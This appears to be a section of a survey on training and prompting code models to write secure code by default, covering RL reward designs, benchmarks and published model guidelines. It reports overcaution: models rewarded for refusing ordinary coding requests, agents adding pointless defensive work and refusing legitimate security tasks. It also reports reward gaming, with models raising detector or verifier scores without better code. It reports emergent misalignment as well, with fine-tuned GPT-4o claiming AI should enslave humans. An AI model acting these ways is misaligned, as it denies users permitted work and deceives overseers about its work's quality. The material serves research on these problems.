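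Training on code can also change how a model behaves in conversation. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed vulnerabilities. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did this. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the vulnerability itself.

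Most of the methods in this section penalise the vulnerable version or leave it out, so they do little to train such intentions into a model. SVEN is an exception because the training for its vulnerable prefix rewards insecure code. He and Vechev tested that prefix only on programming tasks.

There is much less evidence for the opposite effect, in which training on secure code makes a model better behaved in general. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on secure code, and it behaved like the original model. But the original model already showed almost no bad behaviour on the test questions, so the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement. SafeCoder provides a little more evidence, because He and colleagues also tested their six models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Adding SafeCoder to ordinary instruction training changed the scores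 by between −2.1 and +3.0 points, with an average change close to zero.

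## Rewarding secure code in reinforcement learning

Training on pairs of secure and vulnerable code requires someone to collect or generate the pairs first. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and learns from their scores. If the score includes security, the model can learn by trial and error that a query with a placeholder scores higher than one with a name pasted in. It can also learn to exploit any mistake in the scoring.

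### How the loop works

Most of the systems in this section use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation). The model writes a group of solutions to the same request, and each solution i receives a reward r_i. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive A_i and lowers it for those with a negative A_i.

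Suppose a model writes four versions of the customer lookup. All four find Alice, but only one uses a placeholder. If the reward counts only functional tests, all four score the same, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward of 0.5 for passing only the functional tests and 1 for passing the security tests too. The group mean is then 0.625, and A_i is about 1.7 for the safe version and −0.6 for each of the others, so the next update favours the placeholder.

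If all four versions paste in the name, the scores are equal again and the model learns nothing about injection from this request. Reinforcement learning is therefore good at strengthening a protection the model sometimes writes, but poor at introducing one it never writes.

### Three sources of a security score

A training run needs security scores for many thousands of solutions, usually to tasks for which nobody has written security tests. The score can come from a static analyser, from executed exploits or from a trained detector, which is a model that reads code and judges whether it is vulnerable. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, measured the errors of the first two, and Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, measured those of a detector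 they had trained:

| Source of the score | Coverage | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Weaknesses and languages for which it has rules; some analysers need code that compiles | Slow to start, but fast on large batches | CodeQL caught 34% of vulnerable cases and flagged 18% of safe ones |
| Executed exploits | Flaws that an attack script triggers and a rule recognises | Each program has to run in isolation | 3% of successful attacks missed and 2% false alarms, when the attack input was already known |
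| Trained detector | Any piece of code, even if incomplete | One model call per solution | 81% of vulnerable cases caught, but 41% of alarms false |

The error rates come from different test sets, so they are only roughly comparable. The exploit figures are also the most favourable, because they leave out the hardest step, finding an input that triggers the flaw.

The speed of static analysis depends partly on engineering. Wu and colleagues rejected static analysers as too slow for this kind of training, but Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, avoided much of the delay by packing many solutions into one request. Amazon's CodeGuru analyser could then check thousands of them in less than a minute.

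Le and colleagues built FALCON, a system that scores new code by running exploits against it. An attacker model writes scripts that call the code with hostile input. The scripts run in an isolated environment that records what the code does, including its outputs and any commands it runs. Then 21 fixed rules are used to search the record for signs of a successful attack. The attacker model doesn't judge the result, because models are unreliable judges of code. GPT-5.2 classified only 61% of cases correctly from the source code, compared with 88% from the record.

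Attack scripts can be misleading too. A script might replace the function it was supposed to attack, or open a secret file itself and report a leak. FALCON discards such scripts, which made up about 11% of those generated for SusVibes tasks.

### When the reward rises but security does not

Le and colleagues compared these sources in a single training set-up. Half of the reward came from unit tests and the other half from a security score. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and measured the secure pass rate on tasks whose tests played no part in training:

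| Security score used in training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Trained detector | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and detector | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Executed exploits (FALCON) | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and static analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and detector | 52.0% | 77.3% |

With the smaller model, the rewards from the static analyser and the detector kept rising after the secure pass rate on the separate tasks had begun to fall. The model was learning to score higher without writing better code. Averaging the two scores didn't help, but adding executed exploits to either one did, probably because it is harder to get a high score when the scorer runs the program.

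FALCON's reward gives code the full security score unless a rule detects a successful attack, so code that no script managed to test counts as secure. Le and colleagues chose this to avoid penalising correct code. They also reused attack scripts prepared in advance, and they warn that a model could learn to resist only those attacks. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes training attacking and defending models against each other so that the attacks keep changing.

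Even a reward based on mathematical proof can be faulty. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training a model to write a program with a proof of correctness, which a formal verifier checks against a specification. The model could cheat by weakening the specification or adding an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. For the C function that reads a user's name from a packet, it could assume that the name is always shorter than 64 letters. The verifier would then certify the version with no bounds check, because the assumption rules out the attack.

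### SecCoderX: turning old vulnerabilities into new tasks

Wu and colleagues' system, SecCoderX, relies on a trained detector. The system's training tasks come from databases of known vulnerabilities, which contain flawed code but no requests that would lead someone to write it. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes those requests. It first invents five or ten software projects that might need similar code. For each project, it then writes a programming task that is likely to lead to the same weakness in a randomly chosen programming language. It is instructed not to mention the weakness or ask for unsafe code. This produces about 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of weakness and five programming languages.

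One example started from a C function that reads a folder name from a configuration file. An attacker could use a file-system link to redirect that folder elsewhere (CWE-59). Gemini turned this into a Python task about a build server's output folder and a Java task about checking a deployment folder at start-up. The Java task doesn't mention attackers, so it trains a secure default. The Python task includes an instruction to reject any path outside the workspace, which reveals part of the security requirement.

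### Training the detector

The detector is based on Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 wrote example analyses that summarise what a piece of code does, list its possible weaknesses, and examine each in turn. Wu and colleagues trained the detector on 37,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

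When the detector scores a solution, its prompt names the weakness that the task was designed to provoke. This makes detection easier and raised the detector's average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, from 64.0% to 67.9%, slightly higher than the scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a modest result, because a detector that flags everything would score 66.7% on a test in which half the samples are vulnerable.

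A correct verdict can also rest on faulty reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the detector correctly classifies a function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow as vulnerable to an out-of-bounds write. According to its analysis, the code writes to memory before checking the index, but the check comes first. The more likely problem is that the check tests only the upper limit, so a negative index gets through. The detector's training couldn't correct this kind of mistake, because the reward depended only on the verdict.

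### The SecCoderX reward, worked through

Writing tests for 24,000 tasks would be expensive. SecCoderX instead compares each solution with the answer that the model gave to the same task before security training. The reward is

```
r = format + vulnerability + length
    + vulnerability × length × (1 + similarity)
```

The terms have these values:

- **Format** is 1 if the answer puts its code in a marked code block, and 0 otherwise.
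- **Vulnerability** is 2 if the detector finds the code safe, and 0 otherwise.
- **Length** is 1 if the code is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original answer, counted in lines. It is −0.5 if the code is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
- **Similarity** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original code's structure remains, ignoring the names of variables and functions.

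Three answers show how the terms interact:

| Answer | Format | Vulnerability | Length | Last term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working fix of similar length, similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Original vulnerable answer, unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Empty code in the right format | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4 | −3 |

A reward for security alone would give empty code full marks. The last term prevents this by making the security points count against an answer of the wrong length.

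The same term can punish a good fix. The C function that reads a name has seven lines without its bounds checks. Three checks on one line each make it ten lines, or 43% longer, which is within the limit. With a similarity of 0.8, it scores 7.6. But many programmers put the condition and the `return` on separate lines. The function then has 13 lines and is 86% longer, so its length score is −2 and its reward is

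1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1.8 = −6.2.

Three line breaks now make the same secure program score lower than empty code. Keeping more of the original structure would lower the reward further. This problem mainly affects short functions, because longer ones have more room for extra checks.

The reward also doesn't measure whether the code works, because nothing runs it. A customer lookup that binds the wrong variable to its placeholder never finds the customer, but it can still score 7.6 or more because it has the right length and structure. If the model's original answer was broken, the reward still favours answers close to it.

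### What SecCoderX achieved

Wu and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on CWEval and on the code-generation tasks of another benchmark, CyberSecEval. These are the averages over both for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Training | Safety | Function | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
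| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

The combined score, called the effective safety rate, is

ESR = (1/N) × Σ f_i × s_i,

where N is the number of tasks, f_i is a functional score between 0 and 1, and s_i is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it isn't. A safe answer that passes half its tests adds 0.5 to the sum, and an unsafe answer adds nothing. SecCoderX raised this score by 3.4 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of about 10% is the relative improvement.

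Most of the gain came from CyberSecEval, which has no functional tests. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each answer from 0 to 5 on how well it did the task. Wu and colleagues checked 50 answers by hand and agreed with the ratings in the "vast majority" of cases, but rating code without running it can miss errors that a test would reveal. On CWEval, which runs the code, the combined score rose from 32.9% to 34.3%, equivalent to fewer than two extra answers that are both safe and correct out of 119 tasks. The functional score on CWEval fell from 60.2% to 56.1%.

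The comparison with ProSec may also be unfair for this model. ProSec trains a model on pairs made from that model's own answers, but Wu and colleagues used pairs made for CodeLlama-7B. Liu and colleagues tested ProSec on a different Qwen model and found no loss of coding ability. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, ProSec roughly halved CodeLlama's own functional score, so the borrowed pairs can't be the whole explanation. Both papers found that SafeCoder broke much of the code.

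Wu and colleagues then removed one part of the reward at a time. The changes are in percentage points, relative to the full reward:

| Removed from the reward | Safety | Function | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | −6.0 | +3.4 | −2.6 |
| Length | −5.7 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| Similarity | +2.0 | −5.6 | +0.5 |
| Format | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Without the vulnerability term, safety was close to its original level, so the detector's verdicts were useful despite their errors. The similarity term helped preserve the code's functionality but made the model less likely to find a secure solution, and the combined score was slightly higher without it.

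All of these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Without security training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder had a combined score of 41.8%, well above the 35.8% of the security-trained 7-billion-parameter version.

### SRCode: rewards for individual tokens

SecCoderX gives one reward to a whole program, so a missing bounds check lowers the probability of every line, including the good ones. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more precise method, SRCode. A much larger teacher model reads each answer and marks the tokens that implement a protection, and each marked token receives an extra reward of 0.2. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, SRCode divides a penalty equally among all the tokens. Spreading the penalty makes sense because an omitted protection has no particular tokens to penalise.

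In one task, the model had to read an array index from text and return −1 if the index was invalid. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote a correct bounds check but called `exit()` when the check failed, which would let anyone stop the program by sending a bad index. After training with token-level rewards, it wrote nearly the same check but returned −1.

Before this stage, Quan and colleagues fine-tuned the model to detect and repair vulnerabilities. These are the secure pass rates of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on CWEval's C and C++ tasks:

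| Training | Secure pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then token-level rewards | 38.5% |

Ordinary rewards made the fine-tuned model slightly worse, so the token-level rewards seem to account for most of the improvement. The model's scores on two general coding benchmarks didn't fall. Because more marked tokens earn more reward, the design could encourage redundant checks. The method also depends on the teacher, since a protection that the teacher doesn't detect earns no extra reward.

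### Rewards from tests on whole projects

SecureVibe trains a coding agent with reinforcement learning, using real functional and security tests. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research trained Qwen 3.5 35B, an open-weight model from 2026. The study doesn't describe how Microsoft or any other company trains its commercial models.

The researchers first compared this model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks where both wrote working code. The weaker model was less than half as likely to plan and test for unstated security requirements. They therefore fine-tuned it on secure solutions and on examples of planning for security and writing security tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using rewards that ranged from −1 for submitting no code to 1 for passing both sets of tests.

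On new web applications, fine-tuning raised the secure pass rate from 18.5% to 32.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it only slightly more, to 33.9%. On features for existing projects, the rate hardly moved. It was 13.3% before fine-tuning, 12.7% after it and 14.0% after reinforcement learning. One reason is that 15% of training attempts on existing projects earned the full reward, compared with about 30% on web applications. As in the example of four lookups that all paste in the name, the model can't learn to prefer a secure solution from a group of attempts that contains none.

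For such cases, the researchers tried using the model as its own teacher instead. The teacher copy receives hints about the relevant weakness, and the student copy learns to make similar predictions without them. In existing projects, this method had a secure pass rate of 15.3%, slightly higher than that of reinforcement learning.

On BaxBench, which neither method had trained on, SecureVibe raised the secure pass rate by 6.9 points. Reinforcement learning helped more than hints with SQL injection and access control, while hints helped more with path traversal. The access-control result is encouraging because tests can reward an ownership check that a static analyser wouldn't recognise. But the web applications used in training came from AutoBaxBuilder, which ignores missing logins if the task defines no authentication. The training could therefore teach an agent to enforce the access rules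 it is given, but probably not to add a login that nobody requested.

### PurpCode: when refusing earns a reward

A model can also avoid writing vulnerable code by refusing to write code at all. Liu and colleagues encountered this while developing PurpCode, which trains models both to write secure code and to refuse to help with cyberattacks. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples to recall the relevant security rules before answering. For example, when the request is to load a YAML file, the reasoning should include `yaml.safe_load`, which prevents the file from running code. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards code in which CodeGuru finds no serious problem.

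At first, the reward was either 1 or 0, and the models learned to answer without code, which always passed. Liu and colleagues then reserved the full reward for answers that contained secure code and gave 0.8 for a refusal. They kept some reward for refusals because the training also includes requests that the model should refuse. But this still encourages the model to refuse ordinary requests when its code has less than an 80% chance of passing the analyser, because writing code then gets an average reward below 0.8.

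To counter this, the training also included ordinary programming tasks with functional tests, and harmless security questions for which a refusal earned no reward. Liu and colleagues then measured needless refusal with XSCode, a set of 589 harmless coding requests that contain words associated with security. An answer counts as a success if the model doesn't refuse and CodeGuru finds the code secure. The original 14-billion-parameter model succeeded on 83.9% of the requests, and the PurpCode version on 97.3%. SafeCoder's training reduced the success rate to 51.1%.

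Because XSCode also counts insecure code as a failure, part of PurpCode's gain may come from more secure code rather than fewer refusals. But the model also answered 96.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a general test of needless refusal, up from 86.8%. The extra training tasks therefore seem to have outweighed the incentive to refuse.

The measured gains in security depend heavily on how the code is scored. On CodeLMSec, a benchmark that uses CodeQL, the share of secure answers rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. On CWEval's Python tasks, which test whether code both works and is secure, the score rose from 48% to 52%. These scores imply a set of 25 tasks, so the improvement amounts to one more task passed.

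## What secure defaults cost on ordinary requests

Refusal, which PurpCode's first reward encouraged, is the most obvious way in which a security habit can make a model less useful, but there are others. Suppose the developer asks again for an endpoint that looks up a customer by name:

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid input rejected | A rule that allows only letters turns away O'Brien |
| Unrequested features | The model adds an audit log and a limit on requests per minute |
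| Longer code | Every internal function checks the name again |
| Changed interface | A nightly script that calls the endpoint now needs a login |
| Lectures and warnings | Four paragraphs on SQL injection follow ten lines of code |
| Refusal | The model declines to write a test that sends `' OR '1'='1` |

Rejected input and changed interfaces are hard to measure separately. The best available measure is a fall in the functional pass rate, such as QwQ's after SecPI training. Ordinary mistakes also lower the pass rate, and it misses code that rejects a name like O'Brien if no test searches for one. Researchers have measured the other drawbacks of secure defaults more directly.

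### Protection against problems that can't occur

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often coding agents do pointless defensive work. It uses 200 pairs of tasks in 50 open-source projects, and the two tasks in a pair differ in a single fact. In one pair, the agent has to replace an old way of counting bits with a newer Python function. One version of the project supports only Python releases that have this function. The other contains a note that a separate tool still runs the code on Python 3.8, which lacks the function, so a fallback for old releases is useful only in that version.

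Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted each task three times, for 9,600 runs in total. A judge model, which agreed with human labels in 96.5% of 200 test cases, checked the runs for the defensive work. Even when a fact in the project or the request made this work pointless, seven of the models did it in 11.2% to 25.5% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 did it in 58.7%. More capable models were no better at avoiding the pointless work.

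The result depended on the kind of fact:

| Fact that makes the extra work pointless | Agents did the work without this fact | Agents did the work despite this fact |
|---|---|---|
| The problem can't occur | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone or something else already handles it | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The request sets a limit, such as one test file | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has already made the decision | 54.0% | 19.3% |

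Agents mostly respected limits and decisions, but hardly reacted when another part of the system already handled the problem. One possible reason, according to Luo and colleagues, is that the limits and decisions were in the request itself, while the facts about the rest of the system were mostly in the project's files, where an agent could more easily miss them. This matters for logins because the request is also unlikely to include the fact that a company's gateway already authenticates every caller.

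These rates don't measure how often agents overdo security on everyday requests, because the tasks are based on situations in which agents had already been too defensive in real sessions. Much of the extra work, such as running more tests than necessary or backing up files that the project could regenerate, also had little to do with attackers. The closest match to this report's subject is a group of 11 tasks in which an agent might add checks for missing or out-of-range values to a function that only receives valid ones. A bounds check on a network packet is necessary, but repeating it in every function that later handles the same data usually adds nothing.

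Developers dislike pointless defensive work. Luo and colleagues asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 runs that had completed their tasks. They would have accepted 78% of the results unchanged when there was no such work, but only 38% when there was. Even when the addition was minor, such as one or two lines, they would have accepted only 52%. However, the developers could see the fact that made the work pointless, and the rating scale covered maintenance, running time and corrections but not safety. The study therefore can't show how developers would react to a protection they needed.

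AI-written changes are often longer than human ones. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two small models to classify the causes in changes that solved the task but were longer than the human solution. The models labelled overly defensive code as a cause in 20% to 30% of cases, wordy code in about 60%, and work beyond the request in 50% to 65%. Defensive code is thus a common cause of extra length, but not the main one, which fits the small difference in length between secure and insecure programs on BaxBench.

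### Refusals and warnings

Models rarely refuse ordinary coding requests, even with security instructions in the prompt. *SkillShield* (2026) describes a system that writes such instructions for coding agents, and reports tests of six models on 731 harmless software tasks under 36 configurations of the instructions. In 32 of the configurations, models refused at most 0.68% of the tasks. In the worst one, Qwen3 refused 16.3%.

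The difference came from how the instructions described danger. In the configurations with few refusals, the instructions usually named particular command patterns, which harmless tasks don't contain. The worst configuration used broader principles drawn from records of past failures, and harmless tasks can share features with those failures. The experiment counted only refusals, not whether the models completed the tasks they accepted.

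Refusals are more common when the request sounds like an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Every request was legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for equivalent requests without them. If those two groups cover all the conversations, only about 5% of requests contained such words, and those requests account for roughly one refusal in eight. Most refusals must then have had another cause, even though the paper describes this vocabulary as the main predictor of refusal.

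Such refusals come mainly from training against misuse, not from a habit of writing secure code. The two can still interfere, because a developer who asks for a test of the customer endpoint has to mention the attack. Liu and colleagues used XSCode and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval for code that could look malicious. Their 32-billion-parameter PurpCode model answered more than 90% of the requests in both sets and refused fewer than OpenAI's o4-mini, so training for security doesn't have to make a model refuse more.

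Lectures are harder to count than refusals. The closest measurement comes from the ParanoiaEval tasks in which the user had already made a decision. Models did pointless work in these tasks, such as asking the user to confirm the decision again or describing a final version as provisional. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 5.3% of runs and Opus 5 in 70.7%, so a capable model doesn't need to behave this way.

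### What each idiom costs

The three idioms differ much more in cost than in length:

| Idiom | Extra code | Effect on speed | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query | Almost none | Usually none | O'Brien's record loads |
| Bounds check | A line or two | Usually small | Bad input gets an error instead of causing a crash |
| Login | Accounts, sessions and a login page, unless the project has them | Usually small | Callers without credentials can't use the program |

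A parameterised query does everything the user wanted from a query with the value pasted into its text. In rare cases it runs more slowly because some databases plan the query before they know the value, but a developer can deal with this if it happens.

A bounds check is also cheap in most code, as Google's and Apple's measurements suggest. The expensive cases are usually hot loops, the few loops in which a program spends most of its time. Even there, one check before the loop may be enough:

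```c
if (n > buf_len) return -1;
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total += buf[i];
```

A bounds check placed before a loop runs once, however many elements the loop reads. If the check can't be moved outside the loop, the developer should measure the slowdown before removing it. Bounds checks are more disruptive to add when a function receives a pointer without a size, because adding a size parameter means changing every call to the function.

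If a model adds a login to a program that anyone could otherwise call, somebody has to create accounts, reset forgotten passwords and give credentials to other programs. If the developer wanted a public price list, the program is wrong even if the login is well written.

### When a protection is worth adding

A protection is worth adding when

p × H > C,

where p is the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the protection, including any inconvenience to users. If a gateway already checks every login, p is close to zero for a second check, even if the data is very sensitive.

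The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. The private script runs on the developer's own laptop, while the public service holds thousands of customer records.

| Program | Protection | p | H | p × H | C | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private script | Parameterised query | 1% | $10 | $0.10 | $0.01 | Yes |
| | Bounds check | 1% | $20 | $0.20 | $0.10 | Yes |
| | Login | 0.01% | $1,000 | $0.10 | $100 | No |
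| Public service | Parameterised query | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $0.01 | Yes |
| | Bounds check | 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 | $30 | Yes |
| | Login | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $100 | Yes |

In the private script, the likely harm from a missing placeholder is an error on the name O'Brien that wastes a few minutes of the developer's time. Adding the placeholder takes so little effort that avoiding even this small harm justifies it. In the public service, the bounds check would add $30 to a $10,000 computing bill if it slowed the service by 0.3%, which is about the average for Google's services.

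The estimates don't need to be accurate. A login for the public service is worth adding whenever p exceeds C / H = 100 / 50,000, or 0.2%, so the guess of 20% could be almost a hundred times too high without changing the answer. For the script, p would have to exceed 10%, which is a thousand times the guess.

A model often can't tell which kind of program it is writing. Suppose it gives the same answer to everyone who asks for a customer endpoint, and a share q of these endpoints end up as public services. On the numbers above, adding a login to all of them is worthwhile on average if

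q × $10,000 + (1 − q) × $0.10 > $100,

which is true when q is more than about 1%. If the owners of private programs could remove the login for $1 of effort instead of bearing the full $100, the threshold would fall to about 0.01%. Making a protection easy to remove can therefore matter more than guessing correctly who needs it.

The rule's weakness is that a large enough H justifies almost anything. An audit log, a request limit and encrypted backups might each pass the test for the public service, but a developer who asked for one endpoint would then have to review all three as well. Each extra feature also makes mistakes in the others harder to notice, so a model should consider the burden of all the features together.

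### The case for doing only what the user asked

Users often have information that the model lacks. For example, the endpoint may sit behind a gateway, or the developer may plan to delete it tomorrow. Unrequested code also takes time to review and can contain bugs. The developer study shows how often people reject results because of unrequested code.

Predictability is another reason to follow the request literally. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that gave Claude Code harmless tasks. When researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was allowed to do, the share of runs with unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The review suggests that the agent was reacting to the sentence instead of working out its limits from the task. If so, giving agents general permission to add whatever seems prudent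 could lead to many changes unrelated to security.

This is a strong argument against adding a login system to a program that has no users, but a weak one against using a placeholder in a database query. A request for a customer lookup doesn't specify how to write the query, so the model has to choose a form, and the safe form answers the request as literally as the unsafe one. The same is true of a bounds check on a packet, as long as the function already has a way to report an error.

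The argument also works better for risks that only the user bears. A developer can choose to risk their own files, but customers whose addresses leak never agreed to that risk. Strict literalism carries a security risk too, since the detailed technical prompts in the replay experiment caused the most failures.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and both discuss flaws that a model notices in passing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes an example, under "Avoid overstepping", in which a developer wants type annotations for a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function starts from zero, so it wrongly returns zero for a list of positive numbers. If the developer asked for only the modified code, the model should leave the bug and not comment on it. In a chat, it should still leave the bug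 but tell the user about it.

This example concerns existing code. Under a passage more relevant to new code, the model should consider the intent behind a request and the plausible unstated goals of everyone affected, including third parties. But it must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. An agent also has to stay within the agreed scope, even if going beyond it would benefit the user, and should ask for approval if a wider scope would give much better results. Under these rules, an agent that adds a customer search could use a placeholder in its own query, but should ask before rewriting 20 old ones.

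The passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, and the summaries of those revisions don't mention these rules.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, published by Anthropic in January 2026) gives nearly the same advice about other bugs. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one the user asked about, it should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" them, because the user probably wants the code as a whole to work. Claude should also respect "background desiderata", which are standards that users might not mention even if asked what they wanted. For example, users probably don't want Claude to switch to another programming language. Protection against SQL injection seems to be the same kind of standard.

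The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but doesn't violate the safety codes that protect others. It also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does on its own judgement than for things a user explicitly requests. If a developer asks for a customer lookup and Claude writes code that pastes the name into the SQL query, Claude chose that method, so the higher standard would presumably apply.

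The constitution is equally clear that excessive caution is a failing, and its examples include unnecessary warnings, too many questions during simple tasks, and judging a request harmful because of superficial features. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it relies mostly on explained principles because a model can apply fixed rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. An instruction to always add a login would be a fixed rule of this kind.

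Neither of these passages on unstated requirements settles whether a model should add a login that nobody requested. Under both, a model that finds a problem in existing code should normally report it rather than quietly repair it. A coding agent without a chat window can usually report it in its final summary.

### Silent additions, questions and marked lines

The model can write a parameterised query without explaining the choice. The user still gets what they asked for, and an explanation would take longer to read than the code. The same goes for most bounds checks. If a check introduces a new error that callers have to handle, one sentence about it is enough.

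A protection that changes how people use the program needs at least a sentence explaining the change. Otherwise, for example, a developer's nightly script fails and they may spend an hour looking for the reason. A warning can't replace the protection, though, because the user may not understand it.

Asking the user works well when the answer would change the design and the user is there to reply. "Should customers see only their own invoices, or can staff see all of them?" is a good question because even a skilled programmer couldn't know the answer without asking. But a question stops an agent that someone has left to work overnight. OpenAI also warns that too many trivial confirmation requests could teach users to approve everything automatically.

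If the project already has accounts and closes its routes by default, the model can leave the new endpoint closed and show how to open it:

```python
@app.get("/customers")
# @public    # uncomment to let anyone call this endpoint
def find_customer():
    ...
```

If a model requires authentication by default, a developer who wanted a public endpoint loses a few seconds, while one who never thought about access gets a closed endpoint. This default seems the best choice when the request doesn't make clear who should have access and the user can't answer a question. It works less well in a new project without accounts, where the model would first have to build a login system. A simpler option there is to have the server accept connections only from the same computer, as Flask's built-in server does unless the developer changes the setting.

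### Hard cases

A throwaway demo rarely needs accounts, and a developer with ten minutes before a meeting won't want a password-reset page. But demos sometimes go live, and demo-quality designs caused some of the flaws in the audit of deployed applications. The model can use placeholders as usual, fill the database with invented customers and keep the server on the local machine. To put the demo online later, the developer has to change the network setting, and the model can leave a comment there with a reminder to add a login first.

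Whether a teaching example should be secure depends on the lesson. A beginner who asks how to query a database from Python should get a parameterised query, since they are likely to copy the pattern for years. A teacher demonstrating SQL injection needs the vulnerable query, so the model should write it uncorrected, label the flaw, and perhaps put the fixed version next to it.

Some endpoints, such as the login page, have to be public. Many hosting systems regularly call an address such as `/health` to check that a program is running. If that address requires a password, the system may treat the program as failed and restart it repeatedly. The user's request usually makes clear what these endpoints are for, so the model should make them public without asking.

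Sometimes a user explicitly asks for the unsafe form. A developer might want the SQL text with the values filled in, to run by hand in a database console. That request is reasonable, and the model should fulfil it with proper escaping. The decision is harder if the developer says "just paste the name in, placeholders are ugly" about a service that holds other people's records. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to voice its concerns but respect users' decisions about their own affairs, whereas the comparison with a contractor supports protecting the customers. Since a placeholder gives the developer the same results, the model can reasonably use one, as long as it tells the developer and explains why in a sentence. If the developer still insists, the answer should depend on how much the query could harm other people.

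An existing codebase may have conventions that differ from the model's defaults but are still safe. If a C project copies all its text through a function that checks the size, the model should use that function, even if it would have chosen `snprintf`. If a project's gateway handles logins, a new route doesn't need its own login check. But if a project pastes values into its queries, the model shouldn't do the same for consistency. It can use placeholders in its own query without changing the existing ones, and tell the developer where the unsafe queries are.

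## Instructions, checks and frameworks that supply the default

A developer who asks for a customer lookup and gets a parameterised query can't tell why the query is parameterised. Training may have made the model likely to write it that way, but a company's instruction file may also have required it, a scanner may have rejected the first draft, or the project's database library may accept nothing else. In each case, the developer sees a secure default without having mentioned security. Protections outside the model don't require access to its weights, so a team can add them to a commercial model. But somebody has to set them up, and if the maker of the coding tool doesn't, developers who don't think to mention security may not think to do it either.

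### Rule files

Many coding agents read a rule file at the start of each session, such as `AGENTS.md` for Codex or `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) offers sample text for these files because the results depend heavily on what people ask for, as Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*.

The sample covers all three idioms, but not equally well. "Use parameterized queries for database access" is almost all the instruction a model needs for ordinary values. For C, the sample recommends functions such as `strncpy`, but no general rule can supply the size of a particular buffer. For access control, it recommends role-based checks "where appropriate", which leaves the model to determine where they belong.

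OpenSSF's guide tells developers to copy only the relevant parts, because otherwise the model may write unnecessary or even incorrect code to defend against attacks that can't happen. The guide also advises against telling the model to act as a security expert, because this made results worse in some experiments.

### How specific an instruction has to be

A single sentence can help a lot. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks whose descriptions never mention security. They then repeated the tasks with one extra sentence, which asked for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". These are the secure pass rates:

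| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
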